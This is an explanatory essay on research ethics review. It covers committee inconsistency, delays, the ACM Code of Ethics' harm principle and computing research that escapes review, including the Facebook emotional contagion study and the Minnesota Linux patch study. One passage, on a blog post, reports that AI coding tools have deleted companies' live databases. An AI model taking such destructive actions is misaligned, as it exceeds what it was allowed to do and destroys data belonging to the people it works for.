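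The 59% of chairs who thought the drug dose much riskier than daily life were probably right, but 37% put it at a level that a board could approve in some studies that offer the child no benefit. Shah and colleagues think many chairs overestimated the danger because, by the paper's figures, a rush-hour car trip across town is about as likely to kill a child. The figure for the car trip must be far too high. At that rate, a child who made one such trip a day would have about a 1-in-270 chance of dying within a year, roughly thirty times the yearly risk of a traffic death for Americans in general.

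The chairs answered alone, and a full board might have corrected some of them. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) compared the decisions of whole committees. The Health Research Authority, which coordinates England's 67 health research committees, sometimes sends the same real application to many of them. Of the 15 committees that considered a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, nine asked for changes and six refused it. Of the 20 that considered a study of boxes meant to make it safer for newborn babies to sleep beside their parents, 15 asked for changes and five refused it. Two of these committees picked at random would have disagreed about half the time on the herbal trial and 40% of the time on the boxes.

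Their reasons varied even more. The committees raised 130 different points about the herbal trial, and only eight came up in more than half of them. Many of the others concerned the wording of forms. The exercise probably exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because the committees couldn't question the researchers, who might have resolved some of their concerns.

Trace and Kolstoe also analysed a more realistic test, in which a research team submitted one trial on premature babies to 12 committees that didn't know they were being compared. After some correspondence, nine approved it and three refused. All three objected to enrolling babies automatically unless their parents opted out. Informed and fair-minded people can disagree about this principle, and better training might not change that. Making researchers rewrite a form to suit one committee's taste is harder to defend.

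Agreement between boards wouldn't show that they were right, either. The 1969 panel on the Tuskegee study reached a consensus.

### Whether review prevents harm

No study has compared how much harm participants suffer with and without ethics review. In 2011 Abbott and Grady systematically reviewed research on American boards. They found 43 studies but little or no data on what ethics review achieved for participants, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*.

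Reviewed and unreviewed research would be hard to compare directly. *Institutional Review Board Assessment* points out that this would require exposing people to the dangers of research without any review. The comparison would also miss much of the effect, because researchers used to ethics review probably plan more carefully even when a particular board does nothing.

Comparing injuries before and after a country introduces review can also mislead. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, explain that injuries might rise because researchers had started to study more serious diseases, where greater risks are reasonable. They would rather ask whether review helps participants understand a study, whether it makes research less risky, and whether researchers do what the committee told them. Audits and accreditation mostly check a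 committee's membership, procedures and records, so a committee that judged the risks badly can still pass if it documented that it considered them.

Coleman and Bouësseau think that almost any ethics review is better than none in a country that has never had it, because researchers then have to write a plan and document consent. This seems right, and it's probably the best reason to believe that review prevents some serious abuse. But it doesn't show that a second board, or a third month of correspondence, prevents any more abuse.

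Some evidence suggests that many boards get incomplete guidance on checking a study's design. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched for keywords in the guidance that 35 American institutions give to board members and applicants. Only 53% of this guidance mentioned ways to reduce bias, and 10% mentioned controlling for confounders, which are other differences between groups that could explain a result. The search can't show what the boards decided, but members with no guidance on these points have to rely on what they already know.

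The closest thing to a direct test of whether boards notice danger is a 2009 undercover operation by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), in which one board approved a fake surgical gel and two rejected it. Kutz (2009) told Congress in *Human Subjects Research* that the approving board, Coast IRB, described the study in its minutes as "probably very safe". A member of another board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Coast had accepted a false claim that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the gel, though it could have checked this in the agency's online database. Coast's chief executive told BioWorld that boards didn't have to check applicants' credentials.

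The investigators also invented a review board, which had a mailbox instead of an office, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company asked it to approve a new site for a trial involving invasive surgery. HHS registered the fake board online without checking whether the information was true. Three real boards are too few to estimate how often boards miss a danger, especially since the investigators had picked ones with light initial paperwork. But regulators could repeat the test with a hundred boards, sending each the same plan with known dangers hidden in it and counting how many it finds.

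GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) found that neither of the two federal agencies that oversee review boards had assessed how well the boards protect people. GAO recommended that the agencies consult experts on ways to measure this, such as mock applications and surveys of participants, and use those methods where appropriate. It later marked the recommendation as implemented because the consultations had taken place, although HHS had not adopted any new measure.

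Routine inspections are also rare. The Office for Human Research Protections aims for three or four a year, a rate at which it would need about 400 years to visit each of the roughly 1,600 organisations it oversees. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, and has calculated that inspecting every board once in five years would take more than 300 a year. In December 2025 HHS said that staff cuts were slowing its work on choosing which boards to inspect.

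The remaining evidence of benefit is indirect. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, cites an analysis of letters in which committees asked researchers to correct faults. Most of these faults would have caused fairly minor harm, and correcting them is a benefit only if the committees were right to consider them faults. Hunter gives the example of an international study whose researchers complained that an overzealous committee had hampered their work in New Zealand, though one could equally say that only the New Zealand committee had noticed the risks.

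### Delay and paperwork

New Zealand also provides one of the clearest examples of the harm a delay can cause. Researchers gave up on an audit of its cervical screening programme after ten months, so nobody knows how many missed cancers the audit would have found.

But the dispute was about whether the audit was legal, not whether it was too risky. Douglas suggests that committees could leave legal questions to the research institution and tell it when they notice a possible problem. That would have prevented this dispute without abolishing ethics review, so the case counts more against unclear instructions than against requiring approval in advance.

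People can easily blame ethics committees for delays that others cause. In 2019 Petrova and Barclay published a case study of a "low-key" English research project that needed approval from 89 professionals. Two critics objected that this count mixed ethics review with governance, such as the checks a hospital makes before it hosts a study. In *Response to Correspondence from Kolstoe and colleagues concerning our paper* (2019), Petrova and Barclay accept the distinction but reply that researchers experience both as a single approval stage. The two processes can also block each other. A committee may want to know where a study will take place, while the hospitals want the committee's approval before they agree to host it. The figure of 89 is fair evidence of how hard it can be to start a study in England, but it overstates the burden of ethics review, because hospitals would still make their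 own checks if the committees closed.

The worst paperwork comes from asking many boards to review the same study. Dyck and Allen collect several examples in *Is mandatory research ethics reviewing ethical?*. One American team spent about $56,000 on eight further reviews after its own board had approved the study, and concluded that the whole process had no discernible effect on the protection of participants. Another study needed approval from 125 local committees, which took 105,888 sheets of paper. The delays exceeded 36 weeks, and the study lost 17% of its potential participants.

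These cases are extreme, but ordinary review is also slow. Hunter reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers. Silberman and Kahn, in *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards*, conclude that American boards do impose a burden, but that the evidence is too limited to estimate its size. They make an exception for studies at several centres, where review by several local boards is likely to be burdensome.

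### Counting deaths from delay

The most serious charge against review boards is that patients die while researchers wait for approval. In 2011 Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider proposed a way to estimate how many. Their example was ISIS-2, a trial from the 1980s that gave aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug to people with suspected heart attacks. The combination turned out to reduce deaths by about 42%. Hunter reproduces their calculation for the United States:

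19,633 patients a month × 5.6% fewer deaths × 8 months' delay × 75% uptake = 6,538 lives

(The rounded figures here multiply to slightly more.) The 5.6% is the fall in the share of all patients who died, and the uptake is the extra share of eligible patients who eventually got the treatment. With other plausible inputs, the estimate ranges from about 3,600 to 20,500 deaths.

Whitney and Schneider derived the eight-month figure from slow recruitment. Dyck and Allen mistakenly describe it as a delay in getting boards' approval. British doctors could obtain consent by briefly mentioning the research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited 177 patients a month and the United States 12. If the Americans had matched the British number, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner. The estimate assumes that the consent rules explain the whole gap, but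 American doctors may also have been less interested in the trial.

Hunter objects that researchers should ask for proper consent whether or not a board makes them, so the time this takes should not be counted against regulation. He is right about the part of the delay that came from giving patients a decent explanation. But a form can be much longer than a decent explanation, and a person having a heart attack may not take in much of 1,750 words. The rules probably added some delay beyond what proper consent required, but nobody knows how much.

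Hunter also points out that ISIS-2 was unusually successful. Delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths, and many trials have negative results. Whitney and Schneider agree that their example is unusual, so multiplying 6,538 by the number of delayed trials would be absurd.

The objection Hunter considers most important is less convincing. He argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so a delay to one project hardly reduces the total amount of research, and roughly the same number of lives are saved. But people can die because of a delay even if the amount of research stays the same. Suppose each approval takes two months, and a laboratory still completes one life-saving trial a year by preparing the next trial while it waits. Patients get every new treatment two months later than they could have, and some of them die in those two months.

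An Australian estimate by Christie and colleagues takes roughly this approach. Improvements in cancer survival save about 360 more Australians each year, so delaying progress by two months would lead to about 60 more deaths a year. This assumes that all the improvement comes from research and that ethics review delays all that research by two months. Both assumptions are too strong, since Australians also benefit from treatments tested elsewhere and from other changes such as earlier diagnosis.

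According to a book review on Astral Codex Ten, Whitney has since argued that the stricter American system introduced in the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade while causing tens of thousands. Both numbers are very uncertain, and the first is little more than a guess, because nobody has measured what would happen under looser rules. But delay could plausibly cause more deaths than review prevents. A good treatment for a common disease can reach millions of patients, while a trial usually has at most thousands of participants, so even a short delay to a rare successful treatment can outweigh many prevented injuries.

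Comparing deaths leaves out people whom researchers wrong without killing. If doctors enrol patients in an experiment without telling them, those patients have grounds for complaint even if they come to no harm, no matter how many other patients are saved.

### Dyck and Allen against mandatory review

Dyck and Allen, both at Griffith University in Australia, judge review boards by the standards that boards apply to researchers. Research is supposed to respect people, have merit and integrity, distribute burdens justly, and do more good than harm. They argue that mandatory review fails on every count. It disrespects researchers by presuming they can't be trusted, and its merit is doubtful because boards contradict one another about the same study. It imposes heavy burdens on researchers for little benefit and delays life-saving treatments.

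They add that mandatory review encourages researchers to leave ethics to the board and to treat approval as one more administrative hurdle. They would have boards give advice and let researchers decide what to do with it. Researchers whose work posed more than negligible risk would publish their plans for protecting participants. Advance approval might remain compulsory for some research, such as studies of prisoners or people who can't consent, and funders or gatekeepers such as hospitals could still insist on review.

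In reply, Hunter's *How not to argue against mandatory ethics review* (2012) calls these arguments weak at best and says they partly conflict. One conflict is that Dyck and Allen criticise boards for not trusting one another's decisions but also argue that those decisions are too inconsistent to trust.

The critics' weakest complaint is that ethics review is disrespectful to researchers. A rule that applies to everybody doesn't imply that any particular person is dishonest. Honest companies similarly put up with auditors.

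They say that boards rarely stop unethical research because researchers rarely propose any, and they think this is because most researchers are already ethical. But it could equally be because researchers know that a board will read their plans. Both explanations predict mostly acceptable applications, so we can't infer from the applications what would happen if boards could only advise.

Dyck and Allen also discuss two deaths in studies that boards had approved. Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer, died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. Later inquiries criticised the researchers in both cases for telling participants too little about the risks. Dyck and Allen conclude that review is flawed because boards depend on what researchers tell them. That weakness is real, but it's a strange reason to leave the decision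 to researchers. Dyck and Allen's exceptions wouldn't clearly have covered Roche, because those exceptions depend mainly on how vulnerable the participants are, not on how dangerous the study is.

In *Getting the justification for research ethics review right*, Dunn responds that Dyck and Allen have misunderstood what justifies review. Dunn later co-wrote, with Sheehan and Sahan, the defence of review that rests on fair procedure. If review is justified because a fair process has to settle disagreements about research, showing that review prevents few injuries doesn't refute that justification. But the burdens of review still matter. A perfectly fair process that delayed every heart attack trial by a year would be hard to defend if a quicker process were almost as fair.

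Dyck and Allen's argument is therefore most persuasive for research that could do little harm, where even a modest delay may do more harm than review could prevent. For dangerous research, the lack of evidence that boards work is a reason to test what their veto prevents before deciding whether to remove it.

### One board for many sites

The most obvious reform is to stop asking dozens of boards to review the same study. Hunter, who defends review, wants to end duplicate reviews as soon as possible. Since 2020 the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies with more than one American site to use a single board.

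This saves a lot of paper, but it doesn't make boards agree. Three of the 12 English committees refused the trial that would have enrolled premature babies automatically. If each hospital had its own committee and a quarter of them refused, the trial would lose about a quarter of its hospitals. If one committee chosen at random decided for all the hospitals, the trial would have a one-in-four chance of not running anywhere in that form. If that single board overlooked a danger, it would also miss it at every site. Appeals to a second board would help with mistaken refusals, but mistaken approvals are harder to fix because the researchers have no reason to appeal.

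Separate review can also reduce the quality of research. *Challenges in institutional ethical review process and approval* compares hospitals that did and didn't join an international study called PARITY. Among those with data, 82% of the hospitals that joined had boards that allowed researchers to waive consent, compared with 47% of those that didn't join. Other differences between the hospitals may explain part of this gap. But if strict boards keep their hospitals out of a study, its results may apply less well to those hospitals.

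A distant board may also know less about what happens after it approves a study. GAO interviewed officials from 11 American boards, including five at institutions such as universities and hospitals. Four of those five routinely visited research sites at their own institutions, or had colleagues do so. All four also reviewed studies for other institutions, but none routinely visited those sites. GAO says it is unclear how the move to single boards will affect the protection of participants. It might make sense for one board to judge the plan while someone at each site checks that the researchers follow it and has the power to stop them.

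People who dislike separate review don't necessarily agree on what should replace it. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, a survey of people involved in Indian trials, found that only 21% of researchers and 31% of committee members wanted to keep separate review at every site. The most popular alternative among researchers was one designated committee, which 30% chose, while 32% of committee members preferred a joint review. Regional or national committees were less popular with both groups.

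### Review scaled to risk

Another reform is for review boards to spend less time on safe studies and more on dangerous ones. The American system already does this with exemptions and expedited review, and England has a lighter "proportionate review" for less contentious studies. Dyck and Allen complain that such reviews are faster but apply the same standards as a full review.

Scaling only works if someone can tell which studies are safe, and Shah and colleagues found that chairs disagreed about this. Under a scaled system, an allergy skin test might need one reviewer at one university and a full meeting at another. Shah and colleagues called for better data on the risks of research procedures and of children's daily lives. With such data, regulators could publish a list of agreed risk levels for common procedures, so boards wouldn't have to guess. The list would have to account for differences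 between participants, since a blood sample is riskier for someone whose blood doesn't clot.

Boards also need to weigh the risk of not doing a study. Wright, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking ethical reflexivity and oversight in health research through an ecosystem approach*, report on a World Health Organization workshop. They want to keep independent review, but they challenge the assumption that leaving research undone is always safer. For example, committees have often been reluctant to let pregnant women take part in trials, so doctors have to prescribe drugs in pregnancy without good evidence about their safety. Wright and colleagues also think committees can't carry all the responsibility for ethical research, and that funders, universities and journals should take on more of it.

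Institutions could test lighter review before adopting it widely. They could randomly assign half of their low-risk applications to a single reviewer and the rest to a full board, then compare delays, complaints and how well participants understood what they had agreed to. Every study would still get some review, so the test would avoid the main ethical objection to comparing review with no review. Serious injuries would be too rare to compare without thousands of studies, but a few hundred might be enough to show whether full-board review affected participants' understanding.

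## What does the computing profession's code ask of those who cause harm?

People who build software rarely need outside permission to release it, but many of them have a written professional standard, the Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). ACM is an international society for people who work in computing or study it. When ACM updated the Code in 2018, it had nearly 100,000 members in 190 countries and expected all of them to follow the Code, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*.

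ACM (2018) addresses the Code to all computing professionals, including students and "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way". In practice, ACM can enforce it only against its members, and nobody needs to join ACM to work as a programmer. The Code is also a guide for individuals, but companies usually decide whether to release a product.

### From a ban to a justification

Principle 1.2 of the Code is "Avoid harm". The version that ACM (1992) adopted prohibited using computing in ways that harm users, the general public, employees or employers. It defined harm as injury or negative consequences and made no exception for justified harm, so taken literally it forbade a payroll system that put clerks out of work.

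A task force rewrote the Code between 2016 and 2018 and published three drafts for comment. According to Gotterbarn, Bruckman and colleagues (2017), in *ACM Code of Ethics*, some people objected that Principle 1.2 in the second draft was inconsistent with military and police work, where some systems are partly meant to cause harm. Others pointed out that almost every system does some harm. The third draft therefore added a sentence requiring those responsible to make sure that any harm that is "an intentional part of the system" is ethically justified. In a footnote to its comparison of the two drafts, ACM gives a narrower reason for the new sentence, which is to make clear that the Code "does not prohibit working in the defense industry".

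| Version | Duties about intended harm | Duties about unintended harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Don't cause it | Consider possible effects beforehand; undo or mitigate the harm |
| Second draft | No separate rule | The same |
| Third draft, December 2017 | Ensure that it is ethically justified | The same, and minimise it |
| Final text, June 2018 | Ensure that it is ethically justified, and minimise it | The same as in the third draft |

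The new sentence is not limited to weapons or policing. A lender whose software disables borrowers' cars when they miss a payment also causes harm on purpose, and its programmers could rely on the same sentence.

### Becker's objections

Christoph Becker, of the University of Toronto, published his commentary on Principle 1.2 in October 2018. The principle requires people to justify intended harm but gives no standard for the justification, and Becker thinks the standard should include proportionality. He also objects that the principle misleadingly suggests people can justify the harm themselves.

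Becker's model is the research ethics board, which applies a proportionality test and has legitimate authority from outside the project. In his account, the board also decides whether a study is risky enough to need its approval. He argues that purely technical reasons can never justify what technology does to society. He wants the Code to make clear that justification must "in many cases" involve external legitimation, and he calls the prospect that computing will continue to justify its own consequences "terrifying".

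The third draft told designers to minimise unintended harm but not intended harm. To show the problem with this, Becker imagines a team designing a bomb to end a war, which can build either a bomb that disables electronic equipment or a hydrogen bomb. Becker concludes that the draft would make the hydrogen bomb more appealing, since its destruction would be intended.

The conclusion goes too far, because the draft also required the team to justify the intended harm, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify destroying a city if disabling its electronics would end the war. A hydrogen bomb would also spread fallout over people whom the team never meant to hurt. But the example did expose careless drafting, which ACM corrected in the final text by adding that those responsible should "ensure that all harm is minimized". This is the only change Becker wanted that ACM made. He says it is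 unclear what prompted it, because the ethics team didn't respond to his detailed argument.

Harm can be minimised and still be disproportionate. The lender could program its software never to disable a moving car and to allow an emergency trip to hospital. That might be the least harmful way to enforce payment by disabling cars remotely, but collecting some late payments sooner may not justify stranding people who need their cars to get to work.

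The words "ethically justified" presumably cover proportionality, since few people would call a harm justified if it far outweighed the good it did. A conscientious programmer would therefore probably weigh the harm against the benefit even without an explicit requirement. Such a requirement would matter more for less conscientious programmers, who would have to state the benefit and how it compared with the harm.

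The drafters knew that people might misuse the new sentence. The booklet in which ACM published the Code includes a classroom exercise about Pat, who is writing the guidance software for a bomb that destroys everything in an area a kilometre across. Pat thinks accurate targeting is unnecessary because getting close is good enough and Principle 1.2 allows intentional harm. The exercise presents this as a narrow reading of the principle, and students use the rest of the Code to find the people and duties that Pat has overlooked.

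### Harm that people foresee but don't intend

Principle 1.2 has a more serious gap that Becker only touches on. It requires a justification for intended harm, but much of the harm that software does is a side effect. The maker of a self-driving car may be fairly sure that its cars will kill some people every year, without wanting anyone to die. Under Principle 1.2, the company's engineers should consider that harm carefully, minimise it and mitigate it, but the principle doesn't explicitly require them to show that the cars' benefits justify the remaining deaths.

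Becker thinks the distinction between intended and unintended harm resembles the doctrine of double effect, a traditional principle in moral philosophy, but the doctrine works in almost the opposite way. It generally forbids causing serious harm as a means to a good end, but allows harm as a side effect if the good is large enough to outweigh it. The doctrine therefore applies its proportionality test to side effects, for which the Code requires no justification.

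Other principles close part of the gap. Principle 2.5 requires thorough evaluation of a system's risks and "extraordinary care" with machine learning. Under the same principle, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess them frequently or not deploy it. Even so, a team could evaluate the risks thoroughly, find them large, and decide for itself that the product justified the risks.

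### Does the Code contradict itself?

Becker's boldest claim is that Principle 1.2 is unethical by the Code's own criteria. Under Principle 2.3, professionals must obey existing rules unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to, and must challenge rules they judge unethical. In the third draft, which Becker quotes, a rule might be unethical if it had an inadequate moral basis or caused "recognizable harm that could be mitigated through its violation". Becker argues that Principle 1.2 has both faults, and that the Code therefore contradicts itself.

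The argument about harm fails because Principle 1.2 permits some harm but doesn't require any. An engineer who refuses to build the hydrogen bomb prevents a great deal of harm without violating the principle. Violating it would mean doing something like causing harm without justification, which would mitigate little or no harm.

The final text of Principle 2.3 no longer mentions mitigating harm by violating a rule. A rule may now be unethical simply because it "causes recognizable harm", which makes Becker's charge somewhat easier to bring. But even if Principle 1.2 were unethical by that standard, the Code would not contradict itself. It would contain a bad rule and an instruction to challenge bad rules, much as a constitution can contain a bad article and a procedure for amending it. The rest of the charge, that Principle 1.2 has a weak moral basis, depends on Becker's other arguments.

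Becker challenged the rule and urged ACM to start another revision immediately instead of waiting 26 years, as it had after 1992. ACM has not revised the Code since. Its archive of earlier versions still labels the 2018 text "Current", and Lee's November 2026 blog post, *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation*, still uses the 2018 wording.

Lee, a software engineer, applies that wording to AI tools that write code. Some of these tools have deleted companies' live databases. Lee counts this as "unjustified destruction of information" and thinks the makers could have foreseen it. He disagrees with many other critics about the energy and water that data centres use. He would make companies produce a sustainability plan, and perhaps impose a moratorium until they did, but not give up the technology. He presents this as his own interpretation and invites readers to offer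 theirs.

### Judgment without a judge

This is roughly how the drafters wanted people to use the Code. Its preamble describes it as a basis for making ethical decisions, with the public good as the paramount consideration, and states that it "is not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Gotterbarn and colleagues count 76 uses of "should" in the third draft and only three of "must". They explain that principles can conflict, and a professional who "must" follow two conflicting principles would break the Code whatever they did. With "should", the professional can follow the more important one and explain why.

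That reasonably answers anyone who wants a formula for proportionality, which review boards don't have either, but it doesn't address Becker's complaint about who makes the judgment. A code could leave the weighing entirely to judgment and still require someone outside the project to make that judgment.

One of the booklet's fictional cases shows the difference. A company called Rogue Services provides web hosting to spammers and criminals who spread ransomware, as well as to some honest shops. It ignores all requests to stop, and its home country's laws are too weak to force it to. A team of security companies and government organisations then writes a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the malicious services.

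The booklet considers whether the worm might escape to other networks or damage the shops' data, and whether the team had tried gentler methods first. It finds the worm's purpose consistent with the Code, provided that the team takes precautions to confine it. This careful analysis covers much of what a review board would want to know, but it leaves the team that wrote the worm to justify the harm, and never suggests that they get permission from a court or anybody else. The booklet concedes that vigilantes might treat the case as a precedent, and the unilateralist's curse would apply if several teams could each release a worm. In a similar real case from 2008 that the booklet cites, nobody needed a worm because the company that connected the host to the internet cut it off.

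The Code generally respects outside authority where it already exists, but doesn't tell people to seek it elsewhere. In another case, a medical researcher named Quinn has an ethics board's permission to link sets of anonymous data and wants to publish the software that does it. The booklet advises Quinn's team to consult the board again first, though it warns that the members may lack the technical knowledge to see the danger. Principle 2.3 also requires professionals to follow the law, including any law that makes them get approval.

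### Requiring approval that nobody can give

Requiring outside approval might seem pointless. A programmer in 2018 who wanted it for a commercial product would usually have had nobody to ask. If the Code had required approval, members would have had to stop work or break the rule, and most would presumably have broken it. ACM could have offered its own ethics committee, but a society of computing professionals would have struggled to explain why it could accept risks on behalf of everybody else.

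Employers can also block external review. Principle 1.7 requires professionals to protect trade secrets and clients' data, so an employee generally can't show an unreleased product to outsiders without the company's consent. The company would have to ask for the review, and ACM can't require it to.

These difficulties rule out a blanket requirement, but Becker asked for outside legitimation only "in many cases". The Code could tell members to seek approval from a competent body if there is one, and otherwise to have people with no stake in the project review it and record their reasons. Principle 2.4 currently recommends "peer and stakeholder review" whenever appropriate, and the professional decides when that is. The Code could also ask members to help create review bodies where none exist. Principle 3.7 already includes a similar duty for systems that become part of society's infrastructure,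 since computing professionals must ensure that somebody develops appropriate standards of care if there are none.

### Is releasing software an experiment?

Becker's comparison with research also depends on the two kinds of work being alike. A research ethics board examines a plan with a starting date, a set procedure and a known group of participants. Software often has none of these. A team may change its product every day, and a fault may hurt people who have never used it. If every change took the 77 days that ethics review averaged in New South Wales, a company could update its product fewer than five times a year, and its users would wait eleven weeks for a security fix.

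Much of the harm is also familiar. Programmers have known for decades how to stop one customer from seeing another's records, so a committee has little to decide when a company fails to do it. Clear rules and penalties would probably do more good than a committee review.

The philosopher Mike Martin and the engineer Roland Schinzinger defended the comparison in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They described engineering as a social experiment because nobody fully knows how a product will behave until the public uses it. They concluded that engineers owe the public much of what experimenters owe their subjects, including informed consent. Their argument is a good reason to warn users and monitor products after release, but it doesn't show that every release needs a committee's permission, since the uncertainty about a new photo editor, for example, is not very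 dangerous.

The comparison is strongest when a release is new, could do serious and irreversible harm, and affects people who cannot opt out. The worm fits this description, and so does the first driverless car on a public road, which puts pedestrians as well as passengers at risk. In such cases the argument for outside approval is about as strong as it is for a drug trial. But such projects are a small part of what ACM's members do, so Becker's model suits them much better than it suits computing in general.

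### Complaints after the event

The 1992 Code described adherence as "largely a voluntary matter", though ACM could expel a member for gross misconduct. Don Gotterbarn, who led the 2018 update, said in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the old Code, but that "it didn't happen a lot". The drafters added milder penalties, and Gotterbarn said ACM now aimed mainly to talk to people and help them repair any harm.

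Enforcement begins with a complaint. Under ACM's procedures in August 2022, a complainant normally had 180 days from the alleged violation to file one. The chair of the ethics committee could dismiss the complaint, offer the member a way to put things right, or start an inquiry, which ACM tried to finish within six months. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM's journals. A member who rejected the chair's recommendation could get a hearing before ACM's Council, where a penalty needed the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. ACM's president decided appeals at the time, but an Appeals Committee now handles them.

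In the first few years after the 2018 update, ACM received about five to ten complaints a year under the Code, and two to five of them were worth investigating. That is at most about one complaint a year for every 10,000 members. It seems likely that the rate is low because few people harmed by software know who wrote it, whether that person belongs to ACM, or that they can complain, though it may be that computing professionals behave very well.

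The procedure gives people outside a project a say in whether its harm was justified. If the worm had destroyed the honest shops' records, a shopkeeper could have complained about any authors who were ACM members, and those authors could not have settled the complaint by deciding for themselves that the harm was justified. But the complaint would have come after the records were gone. The 180-day limit also suits software poorly, because a dangerous fault can stay hidden for years, although the chair could accept a late complaint. The procedure does not allow ACM to halt a project, and an expelled programmer can keep working.

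### Licences in medicine and civil engineering

Self-regulation was once supposed to be stricter. Anderson, Johnson and two colleagues, who all worked on the 1992 Code, explain that professions traditionally used codes to convince the public that they deserved to regulate themselves. To deter misconduct, a profession would combine its code with an ethics review board. Such a board judges members' conduct, so it is closer to a disciplinary panel than to a committee that approves research.

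American doctors need a licence from a state board, which can revoke it, and practising without one is a crime. States also license engineers, and many construction plans need a licensed engineer's seal. In 1981 two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. Missouri later revoked the licences of the two engineers it held responsible, whereas a professional society could only have ended their membership.

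Britain controls civil engineering less strictly than some countries do. It generally lets people practise without a licence, so much depends on bodies such as the Institution of Civil Engineers (ICE), whose code applies only to members. ICE overhauled that code in April, adding guidance on using AI with integrity and clearer instructions for raising concerns about a member (ICE, 2026). British law does restrict some work. For example, only an engineer from a government-appointed panel may design a large reservoir, because a burst dam can drown people who had no part in building it.

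Computing has made little use of licences. In 1999, ACM opposed licensing software engineers, arguing that it was premature and would not solve the problem of unreliable software. An American licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013 and ended in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

Licences would give computing's ethical standards more force, but they wouldn't provide the approval Becker has in mind, because a licence covers a person, not a project. A standard operation involves deliberately cutting someone open. A licensed surgeon needs the patient's consent to perform it, but needs a review board's approval only if it is part of a study.

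Building permits are closer to Becker's model, since local officials check the plans for each building and can reject them. They can do this fairly quickly because engineers have learned from a long history of fires and collapses what to put in a building code. A new kind of software may have no such rules to be checked against, so whoever approved it would have to judge the risk case by case, as a review board does.

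## Which computing and AI research goes before an ethics board?

Some computing research goes before an ethics board. If a university laboratory pays fifty students to try a navigation app and records how often they get lost, it has to go through the same review as a psychology laboratory. But most computing research doesn't involve experiments like this, and much of it never reaches a board.

One reason computing research may not go before an ethics board is that computer scientists mostly study systems, while American rules apply to research on human subjects, roughly the people a researcher gathers information about. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that boards such as the one at Stanford, their own university, don't count a project as human subjects research if its topic is an algorithm. They conclude that most AI research falls outside the boards' remit.

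Another reason is that researchers can often use public data. Photographs posted openly are generally not private information, so a team can train a face recognition system on a million of them without having any human subjects in the legal sense. The people in the photographs may disagree that posting a picture made it available for research.

The rules also don't cover much of the research that companies fund themselves. In health research, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) report *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026), companies might not submit AI projects to ethics committees because they aren't used to doing so, want to protect their intellectual property, or are doing work that doesn't qualify as research on people. Some rely on an internal committee or pay an outside one, which WHO thinks can be a poor substitute.

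Most of the research that escapes review, such as work on faster ways to sort a list, doesn't need it. But the rules can require review for harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. A researcher who wants to interview ten programmers about their favourite tools may have to fill in a form, while one who builds a system for tracking people across a city's cameras may not. The rules can also miss experiments on people whom the researchers don't think of as subjects.

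### Facebook's emotional contagion study

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread online. It hid some of their friends' posts, choosing ones with positive words for one group and ones with negative words for another. It then counted the emotional words in each person's own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand and slightly more negative ones. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect.

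The study appeared in June 2014 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. One author worked at Facebook, and the other two had worked on the study at Cornell University. They wrote that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Cornell's review board decided it had nothing to review, because Facebook had run the experiment itself and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. The federal rules didn't apply to Facebook, so no outside body reviewed the experiment before it took place.

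Many users were angry when they found out. The journal did not retract the paper, but it added an editorial expression of concern, which *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) attributes to pressure from the research community. In October 2014 Facebook announced that a panel of its own staff would review sensitive research.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and several colleagues defended the study in *Nature*, warning that condemning it could drive such experiments underground. Facebook adjusted people's feeds all the time without asking anyone, and this adjustment drew criticism only because the researchers published the results. The complaint about inconsistency is fair, but it could equally support reviewing the riskier commercial experiments too.

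A review board might well have allowed the study. The average effect was tiny, and American boards can waive consent for minimal-risk research that would be impracticable if consent were required. But a board would probably have asked whether the sample included teenagers or people with depression, and whether Facebook would tell users afterwards. Facebook could have dealt with both points easily.

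### The University of Minnesota and Linux

The Linux operating system runs most of the world's servers. Thousands of people contribute code to it, and developers called maintainers check each proposed change. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, tested whether an attacker could get security flaws past the maintainers. Using false names, they emailed the maintainers small changes that appeared to fix minor bugs but would also have made Linux vulnerable. They said they warned the maintainers before anyone could add the flawed code, and a later inquiry by Linux developers found that none of it had got in.

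Wu and Lu hadn't asked a review board first, because they didn't think of the work as research on people. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted their paper. When other researchers read a summary of it online and objected, Wu and Lu went to the university's board, which decided that the study was not human research. They apologised anyway, and wrote that they had learned not to trust their own judgment about whether a study counts as human research.

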